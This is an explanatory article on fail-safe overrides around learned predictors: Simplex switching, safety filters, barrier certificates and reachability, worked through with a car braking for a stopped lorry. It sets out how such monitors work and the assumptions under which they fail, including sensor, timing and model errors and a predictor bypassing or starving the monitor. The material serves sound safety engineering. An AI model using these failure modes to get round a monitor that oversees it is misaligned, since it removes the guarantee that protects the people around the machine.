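# Fail-safe overrides around learned predictors in brains and machines

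## How an override is built around a learned predictor

A fail-safe override is a fixed mechanism that takes control from a learned component in cases its designers specified in advance, and otherwise leaves that component in control. Engineers put such overrides into aircraft, cars, robots and software. Animals seem to have something similar. They blink at a puff of air without having to learn to, and one model of the brain divides it into a subsystem that learns and one whose wiring comes from the genome.

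Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a straight, dry road, and a lorry has stopped in its lane. A neural network trained on recorded driving controls the car's steering and speed. A short override program runs alongside the network. It takes as inputs the car's speed and the distance to the nearest object ahead, which comes from a lidar (a sensor that times laser pulses). It can only brake, at 8 m/s². A car slowing at a steady rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, which here is 400/16, or 25 m.

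The program repeats its check every tenth of a second, in which time the car travels 2 m. Suppose the network has not detected the lorry and keeps proposing to hold speed. When the lorry is 28 m away, holding speed would leave 26 m at the next check, 1 m more than the car needs to stop, so the program passes the command on unchanged. At 26 m, holding speed would leave 24 m, so the program rejects the command and brakes. The car stops 1 m from the lorry, assuming the brakes act at once.

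The network is the *learned predictor*, the trained component whose output the system uses by default, whether that output is a forecast, a command or a decision. The *monitor* decides, from the sensors or from the proposed output, whether an override is needed. Here it only compares two distances. The *fallback* is the simpler behaviour that takes over, here full braking. The *override* is the replacement or correction of the predictor's output. The *failure case* is the condition that triggers the override, here too little road left to stop in, and the designers set it before the car drives. Other names are common. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) write of primary and backup controllers in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, while Slagel, White and colleagues use "advanced" and "reversionary" in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, work done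 at NASA.

The designers also have to settle the *hand-back*, the return of authority from the fallback to the predictor. An "unlatched" system, in the terms of Hobbs and colleagues, returns control as soon as the failure case no longer holds. In the car, the spare metre stays constant during braking, and once the speed drops below 10 m/s, holding speed for a tenth of a second uses less than that metre. The monitor then returns control to the network and the brakes release, only to go on again a tenth of a second later. In less tidy conditions the switching can keep repeating, which engineers call chatter. A "latched" system keeps the fallback in charge until a separate condition holds: a set time has passed, the car has reached a particular state, or a person has reviewed the problem and released the system.

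Monitors make two kinds of mistake. A *false alarm* is an unnecessary override, such as hard braking for a road sign that hangs well above the car's roof. A *missed alarm* is a failure to override when an override was needed. Which matters more depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a lift, where failing to notice a person between the doors is far worse than an unnecessary stop. On a motorway, unnecessary hard braking is also dangerous.

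### Safe now, and still able to stop

Now suppose the same car is 20 m from the lorry, still travelling at 20 m/s. It has not hit anything, so it is in the *safe set*, the states in which nothing forbidden is happening now. But it needs 25 m to stop, so it is outside the *recoverable set*, the states from which the fallback can still keep the system in the safe set. Even with full braking, it would hit the lorry at about 9 m/s. A monitor that waited for the car to leave the safe set would trigger only at the moment of impact.

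For the braking rule, the recoverable set is every combination of distance *d* and speed *v* with *d* ≥ *v*²/2*a*. At 20 m, the maximum recoverable speed is a little under 18 m/s. In the engineering literature, Hobbs and colleagues call the recoverable set the "safe set" and the larger set the "constraint set".

The recoverable set depends on the fallback as much as on the road. If the program braked at only 4 m/s², the car would need 50 m to stop, and many states would no longer be recoverable. Some machines can't safely use stopping as a fallback. *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robotics by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), points out that a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback may be to circle in clear air. Slagel and colleagues require the fallback not only to keep a recoverable state safe but also to be able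 to give control back eventually. A car that stayed parked behind a lorry for ever would not meet this requirement.

### Why the predictor runs by default

The braking rule could not drive the car alone, because it cannot change lanes, obey a traffic light or go round the lorry. The network can do all of that, usually well, but nobody can show that it will do so every time. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a design very close to the car above and explains why this is hard to show. A deep network captures correlations in its training data, and engineers cannot trace a causal chain from its input to its output. Verifying even simple properties of such a network is NP-complete, meaning that no known method avoids a steep growth in work as networks get larger. Successful verifications have covered only small sets of inputs.

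The monitor can be simple because it has much less to do than the predictor. Bansal and colleagues show that avoiding a collision requires detecting which space is occupied, but not whether a lorry or a pedestrian occupies it. Their checker therefore does no classification. It uses an older geometric method that separates the ground from obstacles in the lidar data and groups the remaining points, which takes about 40 milliseconds on one processor core. An engineer can work out that this method will detect any obstacle above a certain height and within a certain distance. That distance limits the car's speed. If detection were certain only out to 16 m, the car in the example could go no faster than 16 m/s, however far ahead the network could detect obstacles.

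The design relies on the predictor for performance and on the fallback for its safety guarantee. Lui Sha, the computer scientist most closely associated with these designs, states the resulting policy in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008): reject any command that might lead to instability, and otherwise "give it the benefit of doubt". For Sha, it is enough to establish that a command leads to a state the fallback can handle, without establishing that the command is correct.

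An override can also cause problems by intervening needlessly. The F-16 fighter has a system that pulls the aircraft out of a dive when it is about to hit the ground. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, avoid interfering, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots can turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. Building the override around the predictor also lets developers retrain the network without repeating the safety proof, because the proof doesn't depend on the predictor's inner workings.

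Commercial cars use versions of this design, though the failure case is not always as clear. For the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA supplies an end-to-end network, which turns raw sensor data into driving commands, and a conventional safety system that runs in parallel. TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026) reports NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the car goes back to the "simpler, safer guardrail system" when an evaluator rates confidence in the situation as too low. This is a weaker basis for an override than a stopping distance, which follows from physics. If the confidence score is also learned, engineers need evidence that it drops when it should.

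Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories the company's generative model produces. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are moving further towards purely end-to-end systems, which Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai says did not meet the company's safety bar. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour Waymo.

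### Why not average, or vote?

Averaging the commands of the car's two controllers is unsafe. At 26 m, the network commands no braking and the rule commands 8 m/s². At the average of 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop, so it hits the lorry at nearly 14 m/s. Averaging is even worse for steering, because if one controller would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the average steers the car straight into it.

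Voting between systems works only when a majority agrees. Mobileye's *Driving AI* gives the example of three systems that answer left, right and straight on, which leaves no majority. Mobileye instead gives its three systems the separate roles of primary, guardian and fallback.

A deeper problem is that independently written programs tend to fail together. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), a post on the practice of writing several versions of a program and comparing their outputs, argues that even a small probability of correlated faults removes much of the expected gain. For example, suppose three versions each fail once in 1,000 runs. If the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together about 3 times in a million runs, which is about 300 times better than one version. If a shared fault also brings down all three once in 10,000 runs, the improvement falls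 to about tenfold. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) questioned the general belief that diversity makes software robust and proposed relying on a simple component instead.

In an override, the fallback has no influence outside the failure case, and the predictor has none inside it, or only as much as the fallback can accommodate. Shared faults are still possible. If one faulty distance estimate feeds both the network and the monitor, both go wrong, and Gao and colleagues list shared power, memory and scheduling as other ways that both can fail together.

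### Replacing, correcting, redoing

The braking rule completely replaces the predictor's output. This needs only a switch and a fallback that somebody has analysed, but it can be rough, because brakes that are either off or fully on wear the machinery and alarm the passengers.

Another kind of override changes the predictor's command as little as possible while keeping the system in the recoverable set. At 26 m, where the rule above brakes hard, the smallest sufficient correction is about 4 m/s² for the next tenth of a second. However, that uses up the spare metre, and from then on the car needs the full 8 m/s². For smoother braking, the correction has to start earlier and limit how quickly the margin shrinks. Hobbs and colleagues note that this kind of override needs more computation and a more complicated mechanism. A monitor and fallback that pass safe commands unchanged and alter or replace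 the rest are together called a *safety filter*. An override is called a *shield* when the choices are discrete, such as which of four doors a robot may enter, and the designers compute the permitted ones from a formal rule and a model of the environment.

The remaining form checks a finished result and redoes the work if it is wrong. In Sha's sorting example, a fast program that nobody has managed to verify tries to sort the list first. It can access the list only through a verified component that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change them. That component then checks in one pass whether the list is in order. If it is not, or if a timer has run out, a slow but verified bubble sort program sorts the list. The output is always correct, whatever the fast program does. Sha remarks that this would hold even if a person did the sorting.

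Verifying a learned sorter's output before using it works because checking that a list is sorted takes much less computation than sorting it, and because nothing acts on the output until the check is done. In a car, even a tenth of a second of driving can't be undone, and there is often no test for whether a steering command was right. Overrides on physical machines therefore check where a command would lead.

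### Early designs

Checking and redoing is the oldest of these ideas in software. It goes back to the "recovery block" of the 1970s, which ran an acceptance test on a program's output and tried another version of the program if the test failed.

Railways adopted a related scheme in the 1980s. Alcatel Austria began developing ELEKTRA, an electronic interlocking, in 1985. An interlocking prevents signals and points from sending two trains onto the same track. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes two channels of deliberately different design. One did the ordinary work of the interlocking, and the other, known as a "safety bag", checked it against a separate set of safety rules. The first installation went into operation in 1989, and about 15 were running by 1995.

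In the mid-1980s, Rodney Brooks at MIT built mobile robots from layers of behaviour, with obstacle avoidance at the bottom and wandering and exploring above it. The lower layers kept working if a higher one failed, much like a fallback. But a higher layer could suppress the signals of a lower one, which is the reverse of how a fail-safe override works.

The Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, made the simple part responsible for safety. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, it was originally meant to let engineers test new, complicated controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while it ran. Crenshaw (2008) describes it more broadly as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha's favourite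 example is the Boeing 777, from the same decade. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller was based on the control laws of the Boeing 747. The new controller was supposed to stay within the region where the old one could keep the aircraft stable.

In these systems, designers distrusted conventional software that was too complex to verify. None of the systems had a learned predictor, but neural networks later filled the same role.

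### What proofs, tests and records can establish

A proof covers every situation its assumptions allow, including untested ones, but it doesn't apply when an assumption is false. On a wet road where the brakes can only slow the car at 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop. The monitor still starts braking at 26 m, so the car hits the lorry at nearly 12 m/s even though the proof contains no error.

Experiments can test those assumptions directly, by wetting the road or blinding a sensor, but they cannot easily show that failures are rare. Gao and colleagues calculate that after 20 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence, and after 50 trials it could be 5.8%. Lowering that bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and even then it applies only to the conditions tested.

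Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million driverless miles, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. This result reflects the whole system, including its sensors and network, so it does not show how much the validation layer contributed. Measuring that contribution would require reconstructing what would have happened without each intervention, because a successful override and a false alarm both end with no crash.

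Accident investigations can identify the assumption that failed. Bansal and colleagues collected four fatal crashes under automated control for which public reports existed. In three, the system had not detected an object in the car's path, and in the fourth it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ignored the person. Such reports cannot show how often overrides fail, because nobody investigates the journeys on which the override worked.

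## Proofs for designs that switch to a fallback controller

The Simplex architecture is the best-known design that switches outright from one controller to another. An unverified *advanced controller* normally runs the machine, and a simpler, verified *baseline controller* can take over. A *decision module* chooses between the two once every control period, such as every tenth of a second. In the car example, these three parts are the neural network, the braking rule and the monitor.

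In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) explain why the standard protection against failure made it hard to upgrade the software of a running plant. That protection was to run copies of one program on several computers and follow the majority. If a minority of the computers gets a new program, the others outvote it. If a majority gets it, the new program controls the plant even if it has bugs. Their Simplex design lets the old and new programs give different commands as long as both meet the same requirements. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps moving its base. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues reported that these changes could improve control but not make it worse.

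*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes this design as the run-time safety layer for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models.

### The switching rule and its proof

The proof needs a recoverable set that contains no forbidden state. If the fallback runs for one period from any state in the set, the machine must avoid every forbidden state during that period and still be in the set at the end.

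At the start of each period, the predictor proposes a command. The monitor passes it on only if the machine cannot reach a forbidden state during the period and is certain to be in the recoverable set at the end. Otherwise the fallback runs for that period. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, by Damare, Roy and colleagues, states the rule in this form. Checking only the end of a long period would not be enough, because a robot could hit a pillar and be clear of it by the next check.

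Safety follows by induction over the periods. Suppose the machine is in the recoverable set when a period starts. If the monitor passes the command, the machine ends the period in the set, because that is what the monitor checked. If the fallback runs, it keeps the machine in the set. Either way, the next period also starts in the set. So a machine that starts in the recoverable set never reaches a forbidden state.

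This argument requires no assumptions about the predictor, so its conclusion holds even if the network is badly trained or an attacker is choosing its commands.

Suppose the network can accelerate the car at up to 3 m/s². In 0.1 s at that rate, a car that starts at 20 m/s travels 2.015 m and reaches 20.3 m/s. It then needs 20.3²/16, or 25.76 m, to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch at 27.77 m from the lorry, although the stopping distance at 20 m/s is only 25 m. If the threshold were 25 m, the monitor could check the car at 25.1 m and leave the network in control for one more period. If the network accelerated at the full rate during that period, the car would brake too late and hit the lorry at 6.5 m/s.

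This threshold allows for the worst command the network could give. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method as common. The method shrinks the recoverable set by the most that the state can change in one period, and switches to the fallback whenever the machine is outside the smaller set. This takes little computation, but it does not account for the command the network proposes, so the fallback takes over at 27 m even if the network is already braking hard. A monitor that checks the proposed command can wait longer, letting the car hold its speed until 27 m or letting the network brake fully until 25 m.

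### Finding a recoverable set

For the car, the recoverable set comes from a school physics formula. Most machines have no such formula, so engineers often look for a *Lyapunov function* instead. This is an energy-like number, calculated from the state, that falls as the fallback settles the machine.

Suppose a delivery robot must stay within 1 m of a planned line along a pavement. Let *y* be its distance from the line in metres and *w* its sideways speed in metres per second, and suppose the fallback steers so that *w* changes at the rate −*y* − *w*. Define *V* = *y*² + *w*². Its rate of change is 2*yw* + 2*w*(−*y* − *w*) = −2*w*², which is never positive, so *V* never rises while the fallback is steering. If *V* is at most 1 when the fallback takes over, it stays at most 1, and the robot stays within 1 m of the line. The states with *V* ≤ 1 are therefore a recoverable set.

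The monitor's set does not include every recoverable state. A robot that is 0.5 m from the line and drifting outwards at 0.9 m/s has *V* = 1.06, so the monitor would treat it as unrecoverable, even though the fallback would turn it round 0.83 m from the line. Sets derived from Lyapunov functions often leave out recoverable states like this one, so the monitor overrides the predictor more often than it needs to.

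The set of states treated as safe can also be too large. Control engineers often calculate a *region of attraction*, the states from which a controller eventually brings the machine back to where it should be. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, point out that a robot can start in this region and still hit an obstacle on its way back to the path. They remove the forbidden states from the region and require that the fallback controller keep the robot within what remains.

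A *barrier certificate* allows more flexible shapes for the safe region. It is a function *h* of the state that is negative in every forbidden state and not negative elsewhere. Under the fallback, *h* may fall, but the rate allowed shrinks to zero as *h* does, so *h* never becomes negative. The states with *h* above zero are therefore recoverable. Damare and colleagues describe two ways to find *h*. One starts from the largest safe region that a Lyapunov function gives and stretches it into other shapes, which works only if the machine's equations are polynomials. The other trains a small neural network as a candidate for *h*, then uses an optimisation program to search for states where it breaks the conditions. Any states the program finds go into the next round of training. A learned function is acceptable here because the program has to prove that the function meets the conditions before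 anyone relies on it.

For the car, *h* = *d* − *v*²/16 works. It is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop, and it stays constant during full braking. Damare and colleagues turn such a function into a switching rule by estimating how far *h* will fall in the next period and adding a bound on the estimate's error. If the car accelerates at 3 m/s² from 20 m/s, *h* falls at 27.5 m/s, or 2.75 m in a tenth of a second. The rate increases slightly during the period, which adds 0.02 m. The monitor therefore has to switch when *h* is 2.77 m, which again puts the car 27.77 m from the lorry. For other machines the bound also depends on the state staying within its normal operating limits, so the rule checks that too.

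### What the proof assumes

The extra 2.8 m is not enough to prevent a crash on a wet road. If the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², it hits the lorry at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 27.77), or about 13 m/s.

The proof depends on at least five assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. The table gives one way each could fail and the speed at which the car would then hit the lorry. In every case the car is just outside the switching distance at one check and the network accelerates until the next one, which is why the wet-road figure is slightly higher here.

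| Assumption | In the car | One way it fails | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Full braking gives 8 m/s² | Wet road gives 4 m/s² | 14 m/s |
| Sensors | The measured distance is exact | The lidar reads 2 m too far | 6 m/s |
| Timing | The monitor checks every 0.1 s | The next check comes 0.2 s late | 10 m/s |
| Actuators | The brakes act at once | The brakes take 0.2 s to engage | 8 m/s |
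| Disturbance bound | The road is level | The road slopes down at 5% | 5 m/s |

The designers can allow for any of these errors if they know how large it can be. For example, they would add 2 m to the switching distance for the lidar error. Each allowance makes the override more intrusive. If they assume that braking may give only 4 m/s², the monitor has to switch at 53.5 m, about 26 m earlier than necessary on a dry road.

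A margin cannot cover every assumption. The car must start in the recoverable set. If another vehicle pulls out 15 m ahead and stops, the car is already outside the set and no switching rule can help. The lorry must not roll backwards, unless the designers allowed for moving obstacles. The designers must also have listed everything that counts as forbidden.

The monitor and fallback programs must also do what their designs specify, and the network must have no other route to the brakes and no way to stop the monitor from running. In a 1995 design by Sha and colleagues, the untrusted programs in a subsystem could communicate only with one another and with a trusted safety program, which could also handle communication with devices. To stop a faulty program from using up the processor's time, they suggested either measuring how much it used or giving the safety program higher priority.

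### Looking ahead is not enough

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that a switching policy it calls natural and popular does not guarantee safety. Under this policy, the monitor does not use the recoverable set. It simulates the predictor for a few seconds and switches to the fallback only if the simulation ends in a forbidden state.

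Their counterexample has three states: a start, a middle and a forbidden state. At the start, the fallback stays put and the untrusted controller moves to the middle. From the middle, both controllers lead to the forbidden state. A monitor that checks only the next state allows the move to the middle, because the middle is not itself forbidden, and failure is then unavoidable. Checking any fixed number of steps ahead has the same problem, because the chain of states that lead inevitably to the forbidden one can be longer than that.

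The same thing happens with the car if the monitor looks one second ahead and the network holds 20 m/s. The monitor's simulation shows no collision until the lorry is 20 m away, but the car needs 25 m to stop. A lookahead of 1.25 s would be just enough at this speed, but at 30 m/s the car needs nearly 1.9 s. Any fixed lookahead is too short at some speed. In simulations of vehicles and aircraft following a leader, Miller and colleagues readily found cases in which lookahead monitors let the follower break the safety rule, although such violations were rare overall.

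Testing whether the next state is recoverable fixes this, and Miller and colleagues prove it by the same induction as above. They also show that the test can block harmless behaviour. If the untrusted controller in the example could return from the middle to the start, but the fallback could not, the untrusted controller could run forever without harm. But the fallback fails from the middle, so the middle is not recoverable and the monitor never lets the untrusted controller move. Similarly, if the fallback can only brake, the monitor never lets the network steer round the lorry from 15 m, even if the network could do so. A more capable fallback makes more states recoverable, so the monitor can allow the predictor more actions.

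Miller and colleagues propose learning the switching policy. Training rewards each step on which the untrusted controller runs and penalizes reaching a forbidden state, with a penalty too large for any amount of reward to offset. They prove that the best policy under this scheme is safe, provided that a safe policy exists. Training does not necessarily find the best policy, and in some of their tests it did not, though the policies they chose stayed safe. The monitor is therefore also a learned component, and the evidence that any particular monitor is safe comes from testing.

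### Black-Box Simplex

Verifying the fallback is often the hardest part of building a Simplex system. If the machine's equations and limits are linear, engineers can calculate a suitable fallback and switching rule by a standard method. For other machines there is no direct method, according to Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their design does without a verified fallback. An unverified planner, which may itself be a neural network, writes an escape plan in every period, and the monitor checks the plan before anything relies on it. Each period has five steps:

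1. The predictor proposes a command.
2. The planner writes a plan that begins with this command and then takes the machine to safety.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan would keep the machine safe for ever, it replaces the stored plan. If not, the monitor discards it and keeps the old one.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor deletes that command from the plan. If only one command is left, the monitor keeps it and the machine repeats it.
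5. The machine moves to its next state, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose the car is 28 m from the lorry and the network proposes to hold 20 m/s. The planner adds "then brake fully and stay stopped". In simulation, the car holds its speed for 2 m, brakes for 25 m and stops 1 m short of the lorry, so the monitor accepts the plan. The car holds its speed for a tenth of a second, after which the rest of the stored plan is to brake. At 26 m, the network again proposes to hold its speed. This time the simulated car hits the lorry, so the monitor rejects the new plan. The car carries out the stored one and stops 1 m short of the lorry.

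The safety proof also uses induction. The machine starts with a plan that is safe forever, and the monitor replaces it only with another such plan. After the machine executes the first command, the rest of the plan is safe from the next state. So the machine always has a safe plan, whatever the predictor and planner do. If the planner crashes or a check takes too long, the machine continues with the stored plan.

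The monitor can simulate only a limited time, so proving that a plan stays safe for ever requires a separate argument about how the plan ends. A car's plan can end with the car parked, because it will then stay parked. For robots moving on a flat surface, Mehmood and colleagues require that the plan ends with every robot moving in a straight line and that no two of these lines cross. For aircraft, they require nearly level flight, with the distance between every pair increasing for several seconds. In a simulation of 15 F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle, the monitor's checks kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart, just over the 1,500-foot limit. Without the checks, two aircraft controlled by the collision-avoidance networks collided.

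Miller and colleagues list the design as safe only if every safe state is also recoverable. The theorem already requires plans that are safe forever, so it does not need this condition. The condition would apply to a monitor that checked a plan only up to its last command.

A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the safety theorem, but the machine would be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about when the predictor keeps control. If all the predictor's commands lead to recoverable states, the planner always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan, then the machine carries out every command the predictor gives. Real planners miss some safe plans and real monitors reject some, so some overrides are unnecessary.

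Black-Box Simplex still needs an accurate model of the machine. On the wet road, a simulation that assumes 8 m/s² lets the same bad plans through. If the designers know how wrong the model or sensors can be, the monitor can calculate every state the machine might reach instead of a single path. For seven robots, this calculation took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. The range of possible states widens with time because a stored plan is a fixed list of commands that doesn't correct for accumulating errors.

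### Returning control to the predictor

In the traditional Simplex design, a fallback that takes over keeps control permanently, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). They found relatively little work on giving control back. Their own design does this, and also retrains the network while the fallback is in charge. Permanent takeover made sense for software upgrades, because a new program that triggered an override probably had a fault that engineers would want to repair before running it again. It makes less sense for a neural network that misreads one lorry but could drive well for the rest of the journey.

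Returning control to the predictor does not need a new safety proof. The induction covers any sequence of switches, as long as the monitor checks every command and the machine stays in the recoverable set. Control could return as soon as the predictor proposes an acceptable command, as it does in Black-Box Simplex. But this can cause chatter, which is rapid switching between the two controllers, as in the braking car. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes chatter in a simulation of two connected water tanks. The untrusted controller kept the inflow constant to hold as much water as possible, so when the tanks were nearly full, the fallback had to keep closing the valve.

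One remedy is a latch that keeps the fallback controller active for a minimum time, called the *dwell time*. In their 2025 design, Jäger and colleagues return control to the predictor only when this time has passed and its next command leads to a safe state. Their concern is stability, because two controllers that each settle a machine on their own can make it swing more and more widely if control alternates between them. The safety proof would still confine the swings to the recoverable set, but the motion could be very rough.

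Damare and colleagues return control to the predictor when it is likely to stay in control for a while. They require *h* to be large enough to last for a chosen number of periods at its current rate of change. They call the rule heuristic because safety doesn't depend on it. The rule would need adjusting for the car, because *h* does not change during full braking and the brakes would be released at once. The designers could use the rate at which *h* would fall if the network held the car's speed constant. With 1 m to spare and a requirement of ten periods, the network would then get control back at 1 m/s instead of 10 m/s.

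Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, use two boundaries instead of a waiting time. The fallback takes over at the edge of a large region and returns control only inside a smaller one, where a Lyapunov function has fallen below a set fraction of its limit. The robot's state must then cross the gap between the boundaries before the predictor can trigger another override. They argue that switching inside the smaller region cannot make the robot unstable, but the theory behind this requires the Lyapunov function to fall under both controllers, and it may not do so under an unverified network. The safety proof still holds, because the monitor checks every command.

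### Enlarging the recoverable set

A single recoverable set for all conditions must be calculated for the worst of them, as the car's 53.5 m threshold was. The 2026 design by Jäger and colleagues is somewhat less conservative. Their robot follows a path, and how well the fallback can recover depends on how sharply the path bends. They calculate a separate recoverable set for each narrow range of curvature before the robot runs, and the monitor then uses only the sets for the bends ahead. It passes a command if any one of several fallbacks could recover afterwards. This check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. A car could similarly switch at 27.8 m on dry roads and 53.5 m on wet ones, but its safety would then depend on measuring the road's grip correctly.

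Maderbacher and colleagues start with a small recoverable set and enlarge it while the machine runs. When the untrusted controller proposes a command that leads outside the set, the monitor calculates every path the machine could follow if the fallback took over from the new state. The monitor adds the new states to the set if every path avoids forbidden states and either returns to the known set or stays within a group of states that the fallback never leaves. The next time the controller proposes such a command, the monitor allows it. The enlarged set still has the two properties that the induction needs, so the safety proof still holds.

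If the fallback fails from the new state, the program tries to repair it. In a simple example, a quantity has to stay between −3 and 8, and the first proof covers only −1 to 2. The monitor can extend this to 4, because the fallback can bring the quantity back down from there. When the quantity is at 6 and rising, the original fallback would let it pass 8. The program searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back to the set already covered, finds "down, down", checks it and adds it to the fallback. A further repair extends the set to 8.

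Maderbacher and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated racing car at two Formula One circuits. Most of the new proofs came in the first lap, and later laps needed about 40 each. The monitor tests a small block of states around each new state so that each proof covers more states. Larger blocks meant fewer proofs but more failed ones. As the block size increased from 0.25 to 1, successful extensions over 7.5 laps fell from 2,945 to 803, while overrides rose from 123 to 268.

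Checking a command against the existing set took about 10 milliseconds. A proof that extended the set took up to a second, which is too slow for a car that decides every tenth of a second, but the fallback can take over while the proof runs, and the monitor can use the result later. Ten simulated laps with repairs took 4 hours at one circuit and 18 at the other, so the researchers recommend doing this work in a simulator before the car drives. Their proofs apply to a car that is a single point and can change speed instantly, which a real car cannot do.

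## Proofs for designs that correct the output

A Simplex monitor either passes the predictor's command or gives control to the fallback. A safety filter can also change the command, ideally by the smallest amount that keeps the machine in the recoverable set. For example, it might brake at 4 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² when the car is 26 m from the lorry.

Engineers mainly use three methods to find an acceptable command. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest set of states from which the system can still be kept safe, control barrier functions limit how fast the safety margin may shrink, and predictive safety filters plan a path to safety at every step.

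### One theorem for all three

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, prove a theorem that covers every such filter. They divide a filter into a monitor, a fallback and an intervention scheme, which is the rule that produces the final command. The theorem has two conditions:

1. The monitor approves a command only if the machine is not in a forbidden state and the fallback could keep it safe for ever afterwards, under every disturbance within stated bounds.
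2. Whenever the fallback's own command would pass the monitor, the filter's final command passes too.

If the fallback's command passes at the start, the machine stays safe for ever, whatever the predictor proposes. The proof is the same induction as for Simplex. It also needs an assumption left implicit in the two conditions, that after an approved command the monitor will approve the fallback's command at the next check. If the monitor sometimes rejected a working fallback, the induction would fail unless the filter ran the fallback anyway.

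The fallback may never run. The proof uses it only to show that a safe command always exists. With barrier functions, the designers don't have to write a fallback program.

Hsu and colleagues also describe a "perfect" filter, which uses the largest recoverable set and changes only commands that would take the machine out of that set. The best predictor behind such a filter performs as well as the best controller designed with safety built in. One team can therefore design the filter without knowing what task the machine will do. However, nobody can compute the perfect filter for most robots of practical interest.

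The theorem also holds when knowledge is incomplete. For example, a robot might explore an unmapped building in which nothing else moves. The filter treats all unseen space as occupied and rejects any command that would leave the robot unable to stop within the space its sensors have shown to be free. New measurements can only add to that free space, so the guarantee holds. It would fail if a person could walk into the space.

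### Reachability as a game against the disturbance

A reachability program works backwards from failure to find the states from which a system can't recover. For example, a robot moves along a row of cells towards a wall. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. At distance 1 and speed 2, even the hardest braking leaves it at speed 1, so it hits the wall, and the program marks this state as lost. At distance 3 and speed 3, the hardest braking takes it to distance 1 and speed 2, which is already marked, so the next pass marks this state as well. When a pass marks nothing new, the unmarked states form the largest recoverable set.

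A disturbance, such as wind, turns this into a game between the controller and an imagined opponent who picks the worst disturbance within the bounds. The program marks a state if, for every command, some disturbance leads to a marked state. Rufus Isaacs developed the theory of such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. He showed that a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pursuer catches an evader, can be answered by calculating a quantity, such as how close the pursuer gets.

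The same idea gives each state *x* a value *V*, the smallest clearance from failure that the controller can guarantee. With *g* as the clearance now, *u* as the command, *w* as the disturbance and *f* as the model that gives the next state, each backward pass computes

*V*(*x*) = min{ *g*(*x*), max over *u* of min over *w* of *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*, *w*)) },

where the *V* on the right comes from the previous pass. If the clearance is the distance to the lorry and the brakes always give 8 m/s², the value is *d* − *v*²/16, the margin from the previous section. If the opponent can reduce full braking to 4 m/s², the value becomes *d* − *v*²/8, which gives the 50 m stopping distance on a wet road. The filter passes a command if the worst possible next state still has a value of at least zero. Otherwise it gives the command with the best worst case.

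The result depends heavily on what the opponent can do. If the lorry can roll backwards at 1 m/s for ten seconds, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs a gap of 35 m, with 25 m to stop and 10 m for the lorry's movement. If the lorry can roll backwards forever, a car that can only brake has no recoverable state.

According to the theorem behind the method, the controller can avoid failure in the game exactly when the value is positive. The theorem assumes that commands and disturbances have limits, that the equations of motion give a single path for each combination of the two, and that the opponent can react to past and present commands but not future ones. In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) found that well-known versions lacked two further assumptions. The motions that the disturbance can cause must form a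 set without gaps, and the forbidden set must include its edge, so that touching the lorry counts as a collision.

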